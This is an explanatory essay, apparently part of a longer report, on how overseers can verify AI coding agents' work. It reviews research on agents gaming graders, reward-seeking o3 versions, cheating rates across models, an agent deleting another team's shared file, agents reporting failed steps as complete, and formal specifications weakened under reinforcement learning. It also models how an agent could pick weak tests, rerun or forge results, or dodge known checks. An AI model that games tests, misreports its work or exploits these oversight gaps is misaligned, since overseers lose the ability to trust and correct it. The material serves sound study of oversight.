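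Other tasks use official test collections that are public, so an agent could already know the answers. The grader therefore also runs altered versions with new answers. Some of the test programs must stop with an error, so a program that accepts everything can't pass. Claude's compiler would have benefited from tests like that.

To prevent tampering, the grader copies the agent's files to a separate environment and rebuilds the program from its source code. It then runs the program under an account that cannot read the expected answers or change the score. If fewer tests run than expected, the score is zero.

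Zeng and colleagues found many of the weaknesses by attacking their own graders. Whenever an attack worked, they added a check, then tested the check against both the attack and the reference solution to make sure it blocked only the attack.

The shop owner could also test the script on new inputs. Once the agent has finished it, she could make a fresh copy of the original database, add twenty invented customers who registered twice and five invented couples who share an address, and run the script on that copy. She knows what should happen to each of them, and the agent couldn't have tailored the script to their names.

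### Agents that act on what they think the grader rewards

An agent that can't see the test may still have beliefs about it. These beliefs are hard to study because a model that does what it expects the grader to reward behaves just like one that does what its developers want, unless it expects the grader to reward something else.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one long run of reinforcement learning and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents described the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

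| Version of o3 | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards finishing | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 points to 78. Højmark and colleagues saw a similar but less even trend on 14 coding evaluations, where the documents were about harmless style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. When the documents set two other parties, such as users and developers, against each other, the models' behavior changed much less over the run. Training had mainly made the models more sensitive to the grader.

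On evaluations designed to reveal this behavior, two versions of o3 acted on what they thought the grader preferred in 39–42% of runs. These versions had no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the model that OpenAI released. They do suggest that training against tests can teach a model to look for the grader's preferences in general, as well as to exploit particular tests. A held-out test can catch such an agent when it guesses wrong about the grader, but if it guesses right, it passes and the overseer can't tell why. Reading the model's reasoning helps only partly, because the two versions mentioned the grader in their reasoning in only 30–32% of runs.

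What the overseer tells agents about acceptance may also affect how often they cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Of those who then saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% of agents cheated. An overseer who uses several agents on a project should therefore also remove rejected cheats from the records they share.

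### How often current agents cheat

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security startup Gray Swan in December 2026, compares 20 models on 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports a rate of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. The two highest rates it reports are 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

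Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than gaming acceptance tests. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that it includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a large file that another team was using. Gray Swan's cheating rates are therefore useful for comparing models with each other, but they are not comparable with the Qwen Team's 28.57% or Vaid's 33%.

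The best models now rarely cheat on these tasks, so an overseer can avoid a lot of gaming by choosing one of them. But if GPT-6.2 Astra cheated as often in ordinary use as it did on these tasks, it would cheat on about eight of every 1,000 jobs, and the overseer would need some way to find them. Even a model that never cheats can build a database whose features don't work together.

### What an agent loses when it cannot see the test

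Held-out tests protect the overseer by withholding information, some of which would have helped the agent do the work. Zhao and colleagues showed agents more of it by adding tests of combined features to the visible set, then measured the gap with the same held-out tests as before. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 because agents could now see where their features failed to fit together. On the compiler task, it rose by 25 points as agents struggled to satisfy many conflicting demands on the same code. On several other tasks, it barely changed. More visible tests seem to help agents that could do the work but don't know what is wrong with it.

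In one Multi-step SWE task, an agent has to write software that lays out web pages. Claude Fable 5.1 passed every public test but gave some elements the wrong size. The agent had misread the specification, and the two public tests for that feature weren't enough to reveal the mistake. The hidden tests included 22 for it. This is a common way to fail. In 52% of failed steps across nine models, the agent reported that the step was complete and mentioned no problems.

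The runs that passed had often compared their work with something independent, such as an established program that does the same job. In many steps, Zeng and colleagues let agents compare their output with a reference program's on practice inputs. This gives the agent feedback that doesn't depend on its own reading of the specification, while the inputs used for grading usually stay hidden.

An overseer can also hide a requirement accidentally. The tests for one SWE-bench problem needed a function called `get_annotation` that the issue never mentioned. SpecBench and Multi-step SWE both try to avoid hidden requirements by testing only what the specification states or clearly implies.

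The shop owner should therefore tell the agent all her requirements, including that every order must be kept and that couples may share an address. She can also give it some customers she has already sorted out by hand, so that it can check its understanding. She only needs to keep secret which other customers she will look up at the end.

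## What an agent gains by choosing the test, and when allowing it still pays

An agent that chooses its own test can, without cheating, get a careful overseer to accept a lot of bad work. It can pick a weak test, tell the overseer exactly how weak it is, and report the result truthfully. Economists call this persuasion, and they have modeled how much the agent gains from choosing the test and what the overseer can do about it.

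### The prosecutor's investigation

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. She minds both mistakes equally, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for example which forensic tests to order, and the law makes him report the full result.

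The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation and convicts 30% of defendants if the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor gets the most convictions from an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that 70% are innocent and that he designed the investigation to get convictions.

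The same numbers work for finished jobs. Suppose an agent has done 100 jobs, of which 30 are good and 70 are bad. The overseer can't tell them apart, and she accepts a job if it is at least as likely to be good as bad. The agent picks a test that passes all 30 good jobs and 3/7 of the bad ones, which is another 30. The chance that a job is good if it passes is therefore

30 / (30 + 30) = 0.5

and she accepts it. She accepts 60 jobs, and half of them are bad. The other 40 fail, and all of those are bad. She is right about the 30 good jobs she accepts and the 40 bad jobs she rejects, or 70% of the total.

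| Test | Good jobs accepted | Bad jobs accepted | Decisions the overseer gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so she rejects everything | 0 | 0 | 70% |
| The agent's choice | 30 | 30 | 70% |
| A perfect test | 30 | 0 | 100% |

The agent can get at most 60 acceptances from this overseer, because at least half of the jobs she accepts must be good and there are only 30 good ones. If the test passed those 30 and 31 bad ones, a job that passed would be slightly more likely to be bad than good, and she would reject everything.

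The agent's test never helps the overseer, even though its J, the gap between how often good and bad work passes, is 1 − 3/7 = 0.57, slightly better than the 0.55 of the shop owner's email test. She rejects any job that fails, as she would have done without the test, and when a job passes, she does equally well by accepting or rejecting it.

### Demanding more confidence

The overseer can do better by announcing a stricter standard before the agent picks its test. If a share p of the work is good and she accepts only when she is at least t confident, the agent's best test gets a share

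p / t

of the work accepted, as long as p is below t. This is because the accepted jobs include all the good ones, and the good ones make up a share t of the accepted jobs. At a standard of 90%, the agent gets 0.3 / 0.9 of its work accepted, or about 33%.

| Confidence required | Jobs accepted out of 100 | Bad jobs among them | Decisions the overseer gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 30 | 70% |
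| 75% | 40 | 10 | 90% |
| 90% | 33.3 | 3.3 | 96.7% |
| 100% | 30 | 0 | 100% |

The agent still chooses the test, but it no longer gains anything by choosing a weak one. The overseer will find it hard to keep her word, because she would rather accept a job that is 80% likely to be good than reject it. An agent that expects her to give in will go back to choosing the weakest test she would accept when it brings her the work. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that if both sides can fully commit, the overseer can force the agent to reveal everything by threatening to reject any work that is not certain to be good.

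That threat can backfire if no test is good enough. Suppose the best available test passes 10 of the 70 bad jobs, so a pass gives 75% confidence that a job is good. An overseer who insists on 90% then rejects all 100 jobs and is right about 70, when she could have been right about 90 by accepting the jobs that pass. Bergemann, Gan and Li (2023), in *Managing Persuasion Robustly*, study an overseer who doesn't know which tests are possible or what the agent wants. They find that she should commit to a quota, a fixed share of work she will accept whatever test the agent picks.

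If she commits to accepting exactly 30 of the 100 jobs, a perfect test lets her accept the 30 good ones. With the agent's weak test, 60 jobs pass and she picks 30 of them at random, so about 15 are bad. The agent gets 30 acceptances either way, so even a slight preference for good work makes it choose the perfect test. But if no useful test exists, she still has to accept 30 jobs at random, about 21 of them bad. Bergemann and colleagues prove that a suitable quota nonetheless minimizes her worst-case loss compared with an overseer who knows everything about the agent. A quota makes more sense for a company that buys thousands of software repairs than for a shop owner with one database.

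The agent may also hide a good test. If the overseer accepts everything that passes the weak test, an agent that could run the perfect test will claim to have only the weak one, because it gets 60 acceptances instead of 30. Gan and Li (2026), in *Screening for Choice Sets*, show that the overseer must set her rule so that an agent never gains by concealing what it can do. In the example, she could accept a random half of the jobs that pass the weak test. She loses nothing by this, since those jobs are as likely to be bad as good, and both tests now bring the agent 30 acceptances. More generally, Gan and Li find that the best rule sometimes gives an agent no extra reward for proposing a better test.

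### When testing costs money

The discussion so far has assumed that testing is free. In *Research and the Approval Process*, Henry and Ottaviani (2019) make the agent pay for evidence that arrives gradually. Their main example is a drug company that runs clinical trials and wants approval whether or not the drug works. Everyone sees the results, and the company can give up at any time. They compare three arrangements, which they match to stages in the history of US drug regulation.

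| Arrangement | When the overseer accepts | Stage in US drug regulation |
|---|---|---|
| The agent decides when to stop testing and makes one request | As soon as she would rather accept than reject | Before 1938, when companies decided what evidence to present |
| Neither side commits | When she no longer thinks more evidence is worth the wait | After 1938, when regulators gained the power to ask for more |
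| The overseer commits to a standard | When her confidence reaches the standard she announced | After 1962, when regulators could set standards before trials began |

In the first arrangement, the agent stops testing as soon as the overseer is willing to accept. If testing is free and nobody minds waiting, this gives the same result as the prosecutor's investigation, with 60% of the work accepted. The agent can do this just by choosing when to stop, without designing a clever test. An AI agent that reruns a noisy evaluation until the running average looks good has the same power, even if the overseer chose the evaluation.

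When evidence is free and instant, the overseer does best if she keeps the decision. She can commit to accepting only work that is certainly good, and the agent will keep testing until everyone knows which jobs those are. She can get the same perfect result without committing if she keeps asking for more evidence.

Commitment becomes useful when testing costs something. Suppose the agent earns a fee for each accepted job, and any test costs it 35% of that fee per job. It needs at least 35 acceptances per 100 jobs to break even, so the strictest standard under which it will test is 0.3 / 0.35, or about 86%. At that standard, the overseer judges 95 of the 100 jobs correctly. If she demands 90%, the agent can expect only 33 acceptances, so it doesn't test. She then rejects every job and judges only 70 correctly.

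Without a commitment, the overseer would probably ask for too much. Once a job has reached 86%, she will want another test because it only takes time. The agent expects this and gives up on some jobs that more testing would have shown to be good. Henry and Ottaviani find that an overseer who can commit therefore chooses a lower standard than she would demand on the spot. Both sides then do at least as well as without commitment, because the agent tests for longer and gets more work accepted. Their standard is fixed, although one that fell as the evidence worsened could keep the agent testing even longer.

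If testing is expensive enough, or delay costly enough, Henry and Ottaviani find that it is best to let the agent decide when to stop. There are two reasons:

- The agent pays for testing but doesn't count the overseer's benefit from good work, so it always gives up too early. It gives up latest when the standard is lowest, which is when it makes the decision itself.
- The overseer doesn't count the agent's costs or its benefit from acceptance, so she holds out for more evidence than is worthwhile for the two of them together.

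"Best" here means a higher combined payoff for the two sides, not that the overseer gains. When the agent decides, it stops testing as soon as the overseer is indifferent between accepting and rejecting the work, so she gains nothing from the testing. She would rather commit to a standard.

This makes the case for letting an AI agent decide weaker than it is for a drug company. A company's costs and profits belong in the total, but an AI agent's reward probably doesn't. The overseer also often pays for the computing, so the agent has less reason to give up early. Henry and Ottaviani consider a similar case, in which a regulator includes the company's testing costs in its total. If the company is very eager for approval, the regulator should commit to a stricter standard than it would otherwise demand, to discourage trials that cost more than they are worth. An overseer who pays for an agent's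 thousand test runs might want to do the same.

### Effort and control

The more general idea that giving up some control can get more effort from an agent comes from Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a boss and a subordinate both try to find out which projects are worthwhile. The boss picks her favorite if she finds out, and otherwise approves whatever the subordinate suggests, because on average his choice is better for her than doing nothing.

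The more often a subordinate expects his superior to overrule him, the less effort he puts into finding good projects. If she gives him the right to decide, he works harder, but he sometimes chooses a project that suits him better than her. Aghion and Tirole conclude that she should keep the decision when she already knows a lot about it. Apart from the effect on effort, they favor her keeping decisions that matter a lot to her or that she can't trust him to make.

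An overseer who receives forty proposed tests a day but has time to study only two has formal authority over all forty and real authority over two. She should spend her time on tests where she knows something the agent doesn't. For example, the shop owner knows which customers are married couples, so she should decide what counts as a duplicate. The agent can choose how to check that every order still points to an existing customer.

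It's less clear that an AI agent needs a say in the decision in order to work hard. An overseer can tell it to look for better tests, and giving it more computing power may achieve what delegation achieves with people. The agent's knowledge is a better reason to let it choose the test, since it may have read every file in a program that the overseer has never opened.

### If the agent reruns or forges the test

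Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the agent can't hide or distort a test's result after seeing it. They think this is reasonable in settings such as clinical trials, because medical journals require researchers to register a trial before enrolling anyone. Coding agents usually work under looser rules and can run a test many times before anyone else sees a result.

Secretly rerunning a test doesn't necessarily change the outcome. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025), the agent runs tests privately and shows only the results it likes. The overseer doesn't know how many it ran, but she knows how likely each number is. The agent can do as well as the prosecutor if it can always run at least one test, it can't forge results, and the overseer can respond to suspicious evidence in a way the agent dislikes, such as rejecting the work.

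Suppose the agent can run its test twice on each job and show the better result. If the overseer knows this, she gives less weight to a pass, so the agent has to choose a stricter test that passes about 24% of bad jobs on each run. Over two runs, 3/7 of the bad jobs pass at least once, and she again accepts 60 jobs. If she thinks the agent runs the test only once, it can run the original test twice, and about 47 of the 70 bad jobs then pass at least once. She accepts 77 jobs and judges only 53 of the 100 correctly, fewer than the 70 she would get right by rejecting everything.

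Forged results are different because they can stop the overseer from believing any pass. Suppose the agent can forge a pass on a random share of jobs, and the overseer knows the share. If the share is below 3/7, the agent can make up for the forgeries with a stricter genuine test and still get 60 acceptances. Above 3/7, a job that passes is more likely to be bad than good even if the genuine test is perfect, so the overseer rejects everything. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) shows that the agent's payoff can drop suddenly like this more generally when the agent can influence the report, and that more influence can even benefit the overseer.

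One response is to design the test with falsification in mind. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez‐Richet and Skreta, 2022) studies an agent who can secretly falsify what the test measures, but must use resources to do it. The best test for the overseer sets a higher standard than she needs, but also gives bad work some chance of approval, which makes falsifying it less worthwhile. This depends on falsification taking substantial resources, and an AI agent can write a false line in a log with almost no effort.

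The overseer therefore has reason to doubt that an agent will report honestly when it controls its own evidence. In Multi-step SWE, agents often reported failed steps as complete without mentioning a problem, which misleads the overseer even if nobody intended it. She can avoid relying on the agent's honesty by running the agreed test herself, in an environment the agent can't change. The agent would still gain from choosing a weak test, but she would know its true result.

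### If the overseer misjudges the test or the work

In the standard model, seeing a test result can't make the overseer worse off, because she can always ignore it. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) proves that this remains true for one kind of bias in how she updates her beliefs. But it isn't true for every misunderstanding. Suppose the agent's test is "runs without error", which passes all the good work and 95% of the bad, and the overseer takes a pass as proof that the job is good. She accepts about 97 of the 100 jobs and makes the right decision on about 34 of the 100. Kamenica and Gentzkow say that people who are systematically harmed by persuasion are probably not fully rational.

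To interpret a pass correctly, the overseer has to know how often bad work passes the test. She can rarely tell this from the test's code. She can estimate it by running the test on work she already knows is bad, but an overseer who reads "212 tests passed" at the end of a long job usually hasn't done that. For AI agents, the assumption that she knows how often bad work passes may be the least realistic one in the model.

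She also has to know how much of the agent's work is good before testing, and in this example overestimating it is worse for her than underestimating it. Suppose 30% of the work is good. If she believes that 40% is, the agent can use a test that passes two-thirds of the bad jobs, and she is right about only 53 of the 100 jobs. If she believes that 20% is, the agent has to use a test that passes only a quarter of the bad jobs, and she is right about 82 or 83. Underestimating the agent works like a stricter standard if a good enough test is available.

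Overseers of AI agents may be more likely to overestimate them. METR's maintainers would have merged only about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests, so anyone who treats a benchmark score as the share of good work will probably start with too high an estimate. New models also appear every few weeks, and a figure measured on one model may be wrong for the next.

The agent may also know more than the overseer. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that both know equally little about a particular job when the agent picks the test. But an agent that writes its tests after finishing the code may already know which parts are weak and leave them untested.

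The overseer can protect herself with a second check. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that when the judge sees evidence of guilt, even a little extra information would help her, because she is exactly undecided. Suppose the overseer has a quick check that catches half of the bad jobs at random and never rejects a good one. If the agent doesn't know about the check, the overseer catches 15 of the 30 bad jobs that passed and is right about 85 jobs instead of 70.

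If the agent does know about her check, it can choose an even weaker test that passes 60 of the 70 bad jobs. Her check catches 30 of those, and she accepts the other 30 along with the good jobs, so she again judges only 70 jobs correctly. A stronger check helps even when the agent expects it. If it catches 80% of bad jobs, at most 14 can get past it however weak the agent's test is, so she judges at least 86 jobs correctly. An overseer who lets the agent choose the main test should therefore keep her own check secret or make it strong.

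### If the agent cares about quality

The agent in these examples cares only about acceptance. Suppose instead that it gains 1 from each acceptance but loses k if the accepted job is bad. Each bad job that gets through is worth 1 − k to the agent. If k is more than 1, the agent chooses a perfect test, and the overseer loses nothing by letting it choose. If k is less than 1, it chooses the same weak test as before. So an agent that cares somewhat about quality may be no better for the overseer than one that doesn't care at all.

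Kamenica and Gentzkow find a similar jump in an example where a lobbyist pays for a study to influence a politician. The best study for the lobbyist reveals everything if the lobbyist's preferred policy depends enough on the facts, but nothing if it depends on them a little less.

Probably not every AI agent wants acceptance regardless of quality. The best models rarely cheat in Gray Swan's scenarios, which would be surprising if they cared only about passing. But choosing a weak test isn't necessarily cheating, so a low cheating rate doesn't show that a model would choose a strong one. The versions of o3 that acted on what they believed the grader rewarded were closer to the agent in the theoretical model. In Bergemann and colleagues' version, the agent shares the overseer's goal but also prefers some decisions for their own sake. They suggest that this version fits AI agents whose training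 rewards the style of their answers.

Training can also make an agent better at persuasion. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, had language models try to change another model's opinion on disputed claims, and used reinforcement learning to reward a small model when it succeeded. It became about as persuasive as much larger models, and its skill carried over to models it had not trained against. The experiment doesn't show that it would learn to pick weak tests, because its task was to write arguments. But if an overseer's acceptance is the reward, an agent that is allowed to choose the test could learn to choose tests that make acceptance more likely.

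## Tests and specifications that agents write for their own work

An agent that misunderstands a request can repeat the mistake in its own test, which can make the test too easy even if the agent didn't try to make it so. This matters most when nobody else approves the test.

### Telling agents to write more tests, or none

In their study of agent-written tests, Chen and colleagues also changed how much testing the agents did. When not told whether to write tests, the models wrote new test files on 2.4% to 98.6% of the SWE-bench Verified problems, depending on the model. In 2,000 of the study's 5,000 runs, the researchers told two models to write at least one test file for each problem and two others to write none.

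| Model | Instruction | Problems where it started or stopped writing test files | Solved before, out of 500 | Solved after | Change in text the model read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93.2% | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 36.8% | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write tests | 68.0% | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write tests | 74.6% | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

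None of the changes in the number of problems solved was statistically significant. GPT-5.2 solved 359 problems both times, though 27 of them were different the second time. The results don't prove that the tests were useless, because Kimi's true success rate could have fallen by as much as 6.4 percentage points, and agents that wrote no test files could still run the project's existing tests.

The experiment provides even less evidence about acceptance. The benchmark's own tests determined what counted as solved, so an agent that wrote a poor test lost some useful feedback but couldn't get bad work accepted that way. Chen and colleagues did not count how many bad patches passed the agents' own tests, which would be necessary to find out what happens when agents set their own standard.

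Running a test file ended in an error about 20% of the time on problems the agents solved and 21% on problems they didn't. Many of those runs took place while the work was unfinished, so these aren't pass rates for final patches. But they give an overseer little reason to think that an agent's own test results separate its good work from its bad work.

More than half of the conditions in the agents' test files required one exact value. If an agent works out that value from its own reading of the request, a misreading can make the test wrong.

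### When the code and the test share a mistake

Suppose an agent does 100 jobs. It gets 60 right, misreads the request in 20, and makes a slip in the other 20, such as adding one where it meant to subtract one. Its own tests check whether the code does what the agent intended, so they might catch 18 of the slips but none of the misreadings. Of the 82 jobs that pass, 22 are wrong. If the agent writes ten times as many tests, it may catch the last two slips, but the 20 misread jobs will still pass.

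If somebody else wrote the tests and also misread one request in five, independently of the agent, the tests would catch about 16 of the 20 misread jobs but also reject about 12 of the 60 good ones. From each of those 28 failures, the overseer would learn that somebody had misread the request, which she would never learn from the agent's own tests. Asking the agent to review its finished work is a poor substitute, since agents in Anthropic's application-building experiments graded their own work too leniently.

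In *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (2026), Dubray describes a real case of a shared mistake. He built the payment system for his Thai restaurant in Washington State, with Claude models writing the payment code. The software has to keep the till, the card terminal and the payment company Finix in agreement about who has paid. To test it without real cards, the project includes an emulator that imitates the terminal and the replies from Finix.

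Dubray's audit used a model checker, which explores every state that a simplified version of a system can reach, and found seven gaps in how the software handles failures. In the most serious one, a staff member cancels a payment while the request is still on its way to Finix. The customer can then still pay, but the software never checks for the payment. In two other scenarios, the software recorded payments of $16.80 against orders of $21.80 and marked the orders as paid. So checks based on the same understanding as the code can still find many real faults.

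The tests couldn't reveal a mistaken understanding of Finix, the payment service. If the till sends the same payment request twice, Finix refuses the second and identifies the first payment so that the software can look it up. The code expected the payment's ID in a particular field of the reply, and the Finix emulator supplied it there. The real service has no such field and puts the ID in a link. The recovery procedure therefore worked with the emulator but could never run with the real service.

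Dubray discovered the mismatch between the emulator and Finix's sandbox, a practice version of its service, the first time he sent the sandbox a duplicate request. Testing with the emulator could not have revealed it. He calls the problem a "correlated oracle", where an oracle is whatever decides which outputs are correct. The damage was limited because the software had a slower way to recover. The evidence comes from one system, audited by the person who built it, but the mismatch is easy to verify.

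The agent could correct the mistake about Finix by checking the real service, but it needed the owner, Dubray, to correct another. An early version of the fix refunded customers automatically, which would have given every employee the power to issue refunds. Dubray didn't want that, and the agent couldn't have learned this from the code.

### Proving a program against the agent's own specification

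Tests check code on only some inputs. In formal verification, someone writes the specification in a language that a computer can check, and a program called a verifier proves that the code meets it for every allowed input. In Dafny, a programming language designed for this, a specification has preconditions, which define the allowed inputs, and postconditions, which define what must be true of the output.

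If the specification is right, a proof rules out every slip in the code. It does nothing about misreadings, because the verifier never sees the original request. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, illustrate this with a request to sort a list. Suppose the agent's specification says only that the output must be in increasing order:

for all positions i < j, output[i] ≤ output[j]

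A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no two items in the wrong order. GenProg passed its tests the same way, but here the program would also come with a proof that it meets the specification.

The sorting specification is hard to repair. If it also requires the output to be as long as the input, a program can pass by returning a row of zeros. If it requires the output to contain the same values as well, a program can still turn 3, 1, 1 into 1, 3, 3, which has the right length, values and order. The specification has to say that each value appears as many times in the output as in the input. An overseer could easily mistake any of the earlier versions for a correct one.

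### Weak and trivial specifications

In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to write Dafny specifications for existing programs. Their first reward depended mainly on whether the verifier could prove that the program met the specification. The trained models earned this reward by writing specifications that required less of the program. Some were trivial, such as a requirement that the text "abc" equal "abc", and others were weak. For a program that finds a princess in a grid, one model required the answer to be within a certain range of coordinates but didn't require the princess to be there.

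A second version added a reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference written by another model. The new specification had to allow at least the same inputs as the reference and guarantee at least as much about the output, both of which the verifier can check. The results for the largest model were:

| Training | Verifier accepts the specification | Specification is at least as strong as the reference |
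|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 62.9% | 34.2% |
| Rewarded for acceptance | 92.6% | 37.3% |
| Also rewarded for strength | 85.9% | 55.3% |

The first reward raised acceptance by about 30 points but strength by only three. An overseer who looked only at the verifier's results would have picked the wrong model. The risk may be greater when one model learns to write both the code and its tests, because the code can come to pass the tests without either matching the request more closely.

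Yan and colleagues also examined 115 failures from a smaller model trained with the second kind of reward. The specification was weak in 52.2% of them, unprovable by the verifier in 44.3%, and trivial in only 3.5%. This suggests that weakness without any intent to cheat is a much larger problem than blatant cheating. But the model's training had penalized weak specifications, which probably removed most of the trivial ones. Some cases also counted as weak because the comparison with the reference failed for technical reasons. The percentages therefore don't show what an agent would do if it only had to satisfy the verifier.

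It's also hard to say what intent would mean here, since a model in training may drop a condition simply because specifications with that condition tend to fail. For the overseer, it's more useful to distinguish flaws she would notice from flaws she wouldn't. Anyone can see that requiring "abc" to equal "abc" checks nothing, but to notice a missing condition, she has to know that it should be there.

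### Looking for a second program that passes

One way to find a missing condition is to look for a bad program that meets the specification. *AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024) used an early version of this idea. The system translates verified programs from Dafny into another language and writes a new specification for each translation. A model tries to satisfy each new specification with a very simple program, such as one that returns an empty array. If the verifier accepts that program, the system discards the translation. This check would catch the first sorting specification, but it could miss one that only a more complicated bad program satisfies.

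*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that produces a certificate of a specification's weakness, which anyone can check. The certificate contains two programs that provably meet the same specification and an input for which they give different outputs. One example is a program that calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. Its specification, which was labeled strong in the collection it came from, requires only that the answer not be negative. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462, but a program that always returns 0 also meets the specification.

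The tool looks for the second program by changing the first, such as by swapping two items, adding one to a number, or replacing all the code with a default answer. It keeps the changed programs that the verifier accepts and runs them on many inputs. The tool can also certify that a specification is strong if the verifier proves, from the specification alone, that two runs on the same input must give the same output.

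Silva and colleagues obtained certificates for 3,910 specifications, of which 3,323 were weak. That proportion partly reflects the design of the larger of their two collections, for which a language model was asked to write one strong and one weak specification for each problem. But in that collection's single-program files, 70.2% of the specifications labeled strong were also weak. In the other collection, where people had assigned the labels, the certificates showed that about one in ten of the specifications labeled strong was weak. People labeled specifications more accurately than the model did, but they also missed conditions.

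But a specification that allows several outputs isn't always wrong. The shop owner may not care which of two duplicate rows the agent keeps, as long as the remaining row has all the orders. A specification can also be wrong even if it allows only one output. In an example from Amster and colleagues, the request is to remove the first element of an array, but the specification describes the array without its last element. All programs that meet this specification give the same wrong answer, so comparing their outputs doesn't reveal the error.

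### Translating the specification back into English

To catch errors like this, somebody has to compare the specification with the request. A language model that is shown both and asked whether they agree may overlook the difference, because having just read "remove the front element" biases it toward interpreting the specification the same way.

The claimcheck tool therefore uses two models. The first sees only the formal specification and explains in English what it guarantees. The second compares this explanation with the original request, without seeing the specification. In the array example, the first model wrote that the result contained everything except the last element, and the second flagged that the request had said to leave out the front one.

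Amster and colleagues tested this on 3,234 pairs of requests and formal statements. The score averages the share of correct statements the tool accepts and the share of incorrect ones it flags, so random guessing would score about 50.

| Formal language | One model sees both texts | One model sees both texts and a list of harmless rewordings and common errors | Blind translation |
|---|---|---|---|
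| Dafny | 84.0 | 88.9 | 93.1 |
| Lean | 79.7 | 83.2 | 87.9 |
| Isabelle | 81.5 | 85.3 | 91.3 |
| Rocq | 79.6 | 83.0 | 88.0 |

The tool caught 6 to 9 percentage points fewer of the incorrect statements when the first model could also see the request.

But most of the improvement over a single model with the list came from accepting more correct statements. In Lean, a language for mathematical proofs, the tool caught 88.4% of incorrect statements, down from 95.9% for the single model. An overseer mainly worried about false accepts might prefer the single model.

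The advantage also shrinks with better models. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 91.4 and 94.8 when given only the two texts. When also given the list, it did about as well as a version of claimcheck that used Gemini as the second model. The statements in this experiment were short, and most of the errors were deliberate edits. An agent that forgets one requirement in a long specification may leave a gap that is harder to spot.

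### Attacking a specification from both sides

Like tests, specifications can be too weak, which causes false accepts, or too strong, which causes false rejects. Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) checked for both in *SWE-PROOF* when they built formal specifications for all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. Some AI auditors looked for inputs on which the developer's correct code would violate the specification. Others tried to write incorrect programs that satisfied it. Each specification also had to reject the original faulty code and most versions of the correct code with one small change.

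The AI agent that wrote these specifications could see the developer's fix and the hidden tests, so its specifications are like ones that an overseer supplies. Ma and colleagues compared them with specifications that an agent writes for itself. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 different kinds of help and counted how many problems it solved according to the benchmark's tests. The ranges cover three verification systems.

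| What the agent had | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| The issue and the code | 85.0% |
| The same, plus a verifier and an instruction to write its own specification | 83.8–85.6% |
| The same as the first row, plus the functions and files to change | 88.2% |
| The same as the first row, plus a verifier and a correct specification | 94.0–96.2% |

Writing its own specification didn't help the agent, although a correct one helped a lot. The problem was the content of the specifications rather than the proofs, since the agent could nearly always prove that its successful patches met its specifications. In a separate test, the agent wrote specifications from the issue and the code, and on average only 56% of them passed the auditors' checks.

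The most common fault was incompleteness: 42.5% of specifications left out part of the required behavior. Only about 4% were too weak about the functions they covered. If a repair needs changes to three functions and the specification covers two, the verifier will accept the work whatever the third function does.

The benchmark's tests decided whether the agent had solved the problem, so as far as the experiment shows, it had nothing to gain from a weak specification. It still left things out of its specifications. This is better evidence than the failures in *Re:Form* that incomplete specifications are a large problem even without an incentive to cheat. But the auditors are also language models, so their verdicts can be wrong.

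The agent's code and specification also seem to share omissions, probably because an agent that overlooks part of an issue leaves it out of both. When the agent failed to solve a problem, its own specification failed the audit 92.3% of the time, compared with 50.5% when it succeeded. Hard problems could also explain this gap by making the code and the specification worse for separate reasons. An overseer who rejected all work with a faulty specification would reject about half of the correct patches.

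A correct specification can be useful without being formal. When Ma and colleagues supplied it in structured English, the agent solved 97.8% of the problems. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from knowing what the work should do, including details missing from the issue. The formal version is more useful for checking the result. With it, the agent solved 93.6–95.0% of the problems and also proved its work correct against the specification. With structured English, only 80.0% of the patches passed both the tests and an audit that looked for differences from the developer's fix.

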